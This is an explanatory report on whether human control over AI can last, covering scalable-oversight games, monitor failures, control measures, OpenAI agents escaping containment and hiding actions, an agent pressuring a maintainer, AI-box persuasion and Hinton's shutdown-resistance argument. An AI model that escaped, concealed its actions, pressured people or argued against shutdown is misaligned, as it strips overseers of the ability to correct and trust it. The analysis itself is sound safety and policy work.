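A legal requirement would make the most difference at developers that lack such a system. OpenAI's experience in September suggests that the law should also require regular tests under realistic conditions, because otherwise a company may not discover that its switch doesn't work until it needs to use it.

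### Using AI to check AI

OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the Navier–Stokes problem, more than anyone could have read, so any plan to supervise such a group has to leave most of the reading to software. Scalable oversight means using AI to help people check AI systems that they couldn't check alone. In many versions, a weaker, trusted model supervises a stronger, untrusted one.

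Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how often this would work. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which does the checking, and a Houdini, which tries to escape it. Each has an Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two players' scores in that particular game. Equal players each win half the time. A Guard that is 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one that is 400 behind wins 9%.

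A model's score in a game also depends on its general ability. Below some level of ability, it can't play at all. Above that level, its score rises steadily until it plays as well as anyone can. The rise can be steeper for one side than the other. Engels and colleagues had many pairs of models play four games, and used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the Houdini's general score was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

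| Game | The Guard's task | Who gained from greater ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group through discussion | Both, the Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Mostly the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | Both, the Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The Guard | 9.4% |

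Debate looks much the best. But the judge chooses between two sides, and tossing a coin would pick the right one half the time.

Developers could also work in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether this helps depends on how much the game favours the Guard. For example, the final model might be 800 points stronger in general ability, with each point of ability worth one point in the game, while the Guard has a 600-point head start.

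| Steps | Guard's position at each step | Chance at each step | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 points behind | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 400 points ahead | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 500 points ahead | 95% | 65% |

Four steps are better than one, but eight create more chances to fail. Without the head start, the chance of success would be about 1% in one step and slightly lower in two. Developers should therefore look for checking methods that favour the checker, such as requiring a proof that a computer can verify line by line.

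The games are a rough guide at best. Engels and colleagues note that pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping, that real harmful code is harder to spot than their examples, and that strong debaters might work together to deceive the judge. They also measured general ability with a public ranking based on which answers people preferred, which may partly reflect how pleasing a model is.

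OpenAI's monitors provide newer evidence from real work. Unlike the Guards, they can inspect a model's internal activity as well as its words. In September they detected the escape within 15 minutes. OpenAI also tested a new monitoring system by replaying a small set of cases of model misbehaviour. The system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. But because OpenAI already knew about these cases, the test can't measure how many unknown kinds of misbehaviour the monitors would miss. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also acknowledges that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives.

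### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its tasks, and a checker misses 10% of harmful mistakes in general. If the two err independently, harmful mistakes get through in 0.1% of tasks. But if the checker is another copy of the agent's model and misses 80% of the mistakes that this model makes, they get through in 0.8% of tasks, compared with 1% without a checker.

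The company might not notice the difference. If it measured the checker on mistakes made by many different models, it would get the reassuring figure of one in ten. Adding more copies as checkers would barely help because their errors would be correlated, and a large panel of judges with correlated errors is only about as reliable as a few independent ones. Using a checker from another company would only partly solve the problem.

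Working in steps could make this worse, because the model that passes the first check becomes the next checker and probably shares training data and methods with the model it checks. A fault that the first checker missed may then look normal at every later step.

An AI checker may therefore work best alongside a safeguard that isn't a language model. A network barrier doesn't process an agent's explanation, so a persuasive one can't mislead it. The barrier has different weaknesses, such as a wrong setting, but other layers of protection are meant to catch its failures, as the monitors did in September. People are also useful because their weaknesses differ from the checker's, provided that they look at some of the evidence directly, since a reviewer who reads only the checker's summary will miss whatever the checker missed.

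### Comparing the measures

The table sets each measure against the five conditions of control.

| Measure | Condition it mainly serves | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and reviews before release | Judging the result | Delayed releases | They find some faults, but OpenAI's missed GPT-4o's flattery |
| Staged release | Time to act | Slower improvements | Good for faults in single conversations, poor for effects of the whole fleet |
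| Rollback | A means that works on every copy | Keeping old versions ready | It took about a day with GPT-4o |
| Pre-approved change plans | Judging the result | Work in advance and less freedom to change | An established route for US medical devices, untried for general chatbots |
| Logs and identities | Knowing what agents do | Storage and some loss of privacy | Most useful in investigations |
| Permissions and isolation | A means that works on every copy | Less capable agents | OpenAI's barriers failed in July and September |
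| Rate limits and automatic pauses | Time to act | Interrupted work | The market recovered after the 2010 pause, but that is one event |
| Central halt | A means that works on every copy | Lost work after a false alarm | 35 seconds from the order, for research only |
| AI monitors | Knowing what agents do | About 20% extra computing power at OpenAI | Fast detection in September, weak results in games |

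Permissions and a tested halt are probably the best place to start for a company that can adopt only a few of these measures. Neither requires anyone to understand the agents' reasoning. Monitors should come next, because a halt is useless until something prompts a person or a program to use it.

None of the measures mainly serves the fifth condition, judging independently of the system. The monitors may even weaken it, since staff who rely on AI to choose which events to review are no longer judging independently of AI. A company can limit this with little effort by having people read a random sample of the activity the monitors passed as safe. If reviewers read 300 such records and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest are faulty, provided they can recognise a fault.

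## Whether human control can last

At the end of November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Methods of halting, reviewing and monitoring AI that are good enough now may therefore fail later. Even if an off switch keeps working, people might gradually lose the power, or the wish, to use it.

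Hinton expects more capable systems to talk people out of switching them off. Other researchers expect people to lose influence without any system disobeying them. Sceptics think institutions can keep control by ordinary means. Some AI developers think it would be right to hand certain decisions over to AI.

### Hinton's kindergarten

Hinton likes to compare humans controlling a more intelligent AI to three-year-olds running a kindergarten with an adult working for them. The adult could take over without force by promising everyone free sweets for a week. In November 2026 he gave a harsher version, in which a five-year-old has to supervise "an extremely tough adult". Field reports that he added that the real difference in intelligence could be much greater.

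The argument behind the comparison has four steps:

1. AI systems will become much more intelligent than people, partly because copies can pool what they learn.
2. Staying switched on and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a capable system will tend to pursue both.
3. Such a system will be far more persuasive than any person, so it can talk whoever holds the switch out of using it.
4. People therefore can't rely on being able to stop it, and have to make it care about them.

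Hinton illustrated the second step with an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. Hinton takes limited comfort from this, because an AI could understand what people want without sharing that goal. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), Ma reports him as saying that AI systems' main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

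The third step has the least evidence behind it. Chatbots have shifted opinions and raised small donations in experiments, but those experiments did not test whether a chatbot could talk someone out of a duty. The nearest thing to a test is a role-playing game from 2002, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI locked inside a computer. He tried, by text alone, to persuade people to let it out, though they were sure they would refuse. The first two gave in. In three later games with money at stake, Yudkowsky won one and lost two. Five games are little evidence, and he kept the conversations secret, but the results suggest that even a human can sometimes argue someone out of a firm decision.

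The off switch needn't depend on one person. Any one of five officials might be allowed to stop a system. If the system has a 90% chance of persuading each of them not to, independently of the others, it will persuade all five 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With 20 officials, the figure falls to 12%. But if all five must agree before anyone can stop the system, the chance that they all hold firm is one in 100,000. The rule about who may stop a system can therefore matter as much as how persuasive the system is. Real officials' decisions wouldn't be independent, since an argument that works on one will probably work on others. A system could also argue for a different rule or find a way around the existing one.

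Critics also object to the forecasts accompanying the argument. Hinton thinks there is a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity within the next few decades. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called that "not grounded on science" and said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Constantin reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026). But Hinton was assuming the number that Huang disputes. Unlike a crash rate based on past crashes, his figure is a judgement about something that has never happened. Christiano, speaking at the same event as Hinton in November, made a more alarming forecast of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

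### Mothers, babies and updates

Hinton knows of few cases of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one. His best example is a baby, whose crying controls its mother because evolution gave her instincts to look after it. At the Ai4 conference, he expressed doubt about technology companies' efforts to keep people "dominant" over AI and proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" instead, according to Madata.GR's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* (2026).

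The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought this was the wrong way to frame the problem, and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具* (2026) reports that cognitive scientists have argued over whether AI is a new kind of being or only a tool for making predictions. Hinton says that AI is already conscious, which many scientists reject, according to Fabbretti's *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA* (2026). His proposal doesn't depend on that claim, because a system that reliably acted in people's interests would protect them whether or not it felt anything.

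Li's objection is harder to answer. A good mother often overrules her child, but the child eventually grows up and stops needing her, whereas people looked after by a superintelligent AI might never reach that point. The AI would also be looking after millions of people who want incompatible things, and somebody would have to decide whose interests came first. Hinton thus comes close to saying that human control can't last, and he hopes instead that AI will treat people well.

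Updating a model could also remove its concern for people without its developers noticing, since fine-tuning on harmless maths problems was enough to weaken a small Llama model's refusals. In October 2026, Hinton urged developers to build in a lasting concern for people but questioned whether it would endure in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). In earlier talks, he had answered this worry by saying that a mother who loves her child wouldn't want to lose that love. That would help against changes the system chooses to make, but not against a side effect that neither the system nor its developers had noticed.

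Hinton still supports ordinary controls while researchers look for a way to do this. In October, he and about 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for a global organisation that would set rules for containing models capable of hacking and keep a record of failures. He also wants independent evaluators to test models, and compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. But ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that people will fail to understand some of what AI tells them, just as rats don't understand prime numbers. That would matter more for advice on running a country than for proofs, which a computer can check.

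### Losing influence without a revolt

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control permanently without any AI system seizing power. Even systems that do what their owners ask could cause this.

One argument that human control may not last starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and songs and beliefs survive only if people pass them on. If AI can fill most of these roles more cheaply, competition will push each institution to use it. A company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country with slower human officials may fall behind its rivals. People could still vote and shop, but they would have less bargaining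 power. Losing influence in one area would also make it harder to regain in the others. For example, companies that need few workers could spend their profits lobbying against a tax on AI.

A government that gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on people's pay has to listen to workers, because a general strike would quickly cut off most of its income. If taxes on AI companies' profits later supply 90% of its revenue and taxes on pay only 10%, the same strike would cost it a tenth, even though workers would have the same legal right to strike. Some oil states offer a partial precedent, because rulers funded by oil depend less on their citizens' taxes.

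Economic usefulness isn't the only thing that keeps a government responsive, so it is hard to say how quickly people's influence would fade. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet politicians in democracies court them because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after finding a great deal of oil. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that Norway still needed Norwegians to run the country. Neither case involves a state that could manage without nearly everybody.

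Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that human control is fading more slowly than people who expect AI to sideline humans had predicted. In an October 2026 lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he imagined describing today's AI to someone with that view five or ten years ago. That person would probably have predicted far more unemployment and a much greater loss of human power than has occurred. This is good evidence that the pace was overestimated. It is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because the argument that humans will lose control concerns a time when AI does most work more cheaply than people. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies start to beat human ones, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to go.

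The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions whether civilisation is still organised around human flourishing, and how anyone would measure this. If it isn't, the decline may have begun long before AI. AI could still speed it up, but rules about AI alone would then be too narrow a remedy.

### Harari on handing over authority

Kulveit and colleagues focus on competitive pressure, while Harari gives more weight to convenience. In his 2018 Atlantic article, he observed that billions of people already trusted Google to find information for them and were becoming less able to find it on their own. Drivers had come to rely on it for directions in the same way. He expected people to go on to ask AI what to study and whom to marry, without being forced, because each answer would be a little better than their own.

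Convenience and competition need different remedies, because a person can stop asking a chatbot for advice and lose little, while a company can't easily refuse a technology that halves its rivals' costs.

Harari has since changed his view of whether AI will obey. In 2018 he thought it probably always would, so he feared the people giving the orders. His 2024 book *Nexus* treats AI as an agent rather than a tool, because it can make decisions and produce new ideas by itself. One of his main examples is Myanmar, where Facebook's algorithms helped spread hatred of the Rohingya minority in 2016 and 2017. Facebook's managers had set the algorithms to increase engagement (the time and attention people gave the site), not to spread hatred, and Harari holds the algorithms partly responsible.

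The example fits his earlier view nearly as well. The algorithms increased engagement, as the company intended, and hateful posts turned out to be effective at this. A system can follow its instructions exactly and still do something that nobody chose. The algorithms also weren't agents in the narrower sense of models that use tools and take several steps towards a goal.

*Nexus* argues that even dictators could lose control to AI. The Roman emperor Tiberius came to depend on Sejanus, the commander of his guard, who controlled what information reached him. A modern ruler who gets all his information and advice from an AI system could become just as dependent on it. The elite that Harari worried about in 2018 might therefore lose control along with everyone else.

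*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO on his latest fear, that in 5, 10 or 20 years people may "have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. This could happen even if AI systems were obedient and no dictator took power. Few people understand all of finance now, but in that future no human expert would understand it either, so nobody could explain to a parliament what had gone wrong.

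### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think these accounts move too quickly from what AI can do to what happens in the world. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both took decades to change the world, and people remained in charge of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing better methods from building useful products, and both from getting people to adopt them. A company can release a new model overnight, but a hospital has to change its records, its staff's work and its legal responsibilities before it can rely on one. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also caution against reading too much into the number of people who try AI. One survey found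 that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Slow adoption gives institutions time to set conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor see many forms of control, such as audits, limited permissions and automatic cut-outs, between approving every action and letting a system run unchecked. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also reject Hinton's third step and predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think experiments in which participants lose nothing by agreeing provide little evidence about this.

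In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a November 2025 article they wrote with forecasters who expect much faster progress, they agreed that an AI able to do everything the best humans can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Both groups also agreed that AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing.

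The agent incidents of 2026 are a fair test of the theory, and they partly support it. When OpenAI's containment failed in September, the company responded with better isolation, closer monitoring and faster halting, which are ordinary engineering remedies of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The agent in AISI's test that invented its own supporters failed because the maintainer it was pressuring refused.

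However, slow adoption did not protect the victims of attacks by AI agents. Hugging Face had not put OpenAI's agents in charge of anything when hundreds of them attacked it in July. The Harvard Crimson reports that in October a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites. Somebody else's agents could attack a hospital tomorrow, even if the hospital takes ten years to adopt an AI system itself.

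Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, including using AI to find weaknesses before attackers do. This is already happening. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes how leading AI systems found critical flaws in the internet's core infrastructure, and how disclosing those flaws is part of an urgent effort to strengthen software worldwide. But people still have to install the fixes, and an institution that is slow to adopt AI may be just as slow to install them.

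AI developers are the other difficulty for the theory, because they adopt their own products very fast. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September. A theory based on cautious hospitals and slow factories may describe most of the economy but not the few companies whose decisions matter most for control.

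### The dispute of November 2026

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, November 25, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should.

The argument for handing control to AI starts with self-driving cars. If statistics show that they are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. If self-driving cars had 80% fewer fatal crashes, a country with 30,000 road deaths a year would have 24,000 avoidable deaths each year it insisted on human drivers. The same reasoning would apply to an AI that could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. At some point, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

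Mills linked this view to remarks made in February by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. Mills also noted that Amodei expected people to want to keep control in many cases, even where AI would decide better. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had argued for human control in many public remarks, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

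Executives at rival companies took the opposing position without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never trade away self-determination for efficiency or security. Constantin reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Amodei called letting AI govern "a terrible idea", but considered letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, a separate question on which he had mixed views. Earlier that month, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Axios stood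 by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans, such as "human control and agency", "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, agreed with him. The complaint is reasonable because OpenAI and Meta also sell AI that does more and more work by itself. Both sides also have commercial interests in the dispute. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and some AI leaders told Axios they feared that talk of handing over decisions would feed a public backlash.

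Hardly anyone in the dispute says publicly that AI should rule. Ball thinks people in the industry mostly believe it will, and says they accept this as inevitable without agreeing that it is good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a big AI lab who expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity. He said he didn't prefer this outcome but could see no other option once superintelligence arrives. Such resignation could help make the prediction come true if people who might have objected decide there is no point.

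Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but it is harder to apply when a model is copied many times. A clerk who decides one claim for housing benefit is completing a task. If copies of one model decide every claim in the country, a slight change in how the model weighs evidence alters thousands of families' incomes, which is normally a matter for a parliament. The best reply is that parliaments already delegate to civil servants, set the rules and change them when the results are bad. That works for AI too, as long as somebody examines the decisions as a whole and the parliament can still understand and reverse them.

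### Burnham's four guardrails

Five days after the Axios report, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, as the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

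- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Amodei could probably sign this. In the first guardrail, "always retain control" requires only that people can notice trouble and intervene. Requiring them to approve every decision would rule out robotaxis. People who agree on the principle therefore still have to make the harder decisions about particular uses.

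The guardrails deal better with systems that go wrong than with the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which governments and companies slowly stop needing people. That could happen even if AI did what its users wanted, developers were honest and inspectors were independent. The first guardrail also doesn't specify who "people" are, and a company, its customers and an elected government may want different things from the same system.

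### Where the four answers part

| | Does persuasion keep growing with capability? | Do copies act in concert? | Can institutions refuse to delegate? | Can people take power back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Yes, far beyond human ability | Yes, it has already happened | Only until AI is much smarter than people | No, there is no second chance |
| Gradual disempowerment | The argument doesn't need it | The argument doesn't need it | Competition makes it steadily harder | Less and less |
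| AI as normal technology | Not enough to make people act against their interests | Ordinary safeguards can limit it | Yes, and most adopt slowly anyway | Yes, by ordinary means |
| Rightful delegation | Not central | Not central | Yes, but refusing can cost lives | It must stay possible if people are to govern themselves |

In the British experiments, training with ten times more computing power made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive on a 100-point opinion scale. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points, far less than the gap between an adult and a three-year-old. Changes in later training can add more, and faster. Current AI also seems to persuade mainly by producing facts quickly, which gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor. But this trend comes from systems about as persuasive as humans, so it can't settle what a far more intelligent system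 could do. Researchers could get better evidence by paying people to keep a system switched off while it argues with them, and repeating the test with each new model.

Copies of an AI system don't cooperate just because they have identical weights. Waymo's cars, for example, blocked one another. But the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can cooperate without anyone planning it. According to Ma, Hinton stressed that the agents worked out how to collaborate and also conspired to hide what they had done from researchers. However, they had been told to find out how to exploit a software flaw, so their shared purpose came from people. There is much less evidence that copies working for different users on unrelated tasks would combine against those users. Copies can also do harm without cooperating, by making the same choice at the same time.

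California was able to ban Waymo's cars from its freeways because the ban did the state little harm and no rival could gain an advantage over it by allowing them. Refusing to delegate to AI is much harder between competitors. As Amodei's remark about weapons shows, even someone who dislikes autonomous weapons may accept them if an enemy has them. AI developers face the same pressure, since each can say that a rival will automate its research if it doesn't. This supports Kulveit and colleagues on arms races and leading labs, and Narayanan and Kapoor on roads and hospitals, where one regulator covers everybody. Competitive pressure is also the best argument for Burnham's attempt at an international agreement, because no country has to fear falling behind by keeping a rule that its rivals also keep.

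OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update because it still had the older version. When the fallback is human skill, that skill may decline as people rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain some of the fall.

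The number of staff matters as well as their skill. A hospital with 20 radiologists who each read 100 scans a day can handle 2,000 daily. Once an AI system reads most of them, the hospital may keep only four radiologists. It still has the legal right to switch the system off, but if it does, 1,600 scans will go unread that day. It could protect itself by keeping more radiologists and having them read some scans unaided every week, but it would lose some of the savings that made the system attractive.
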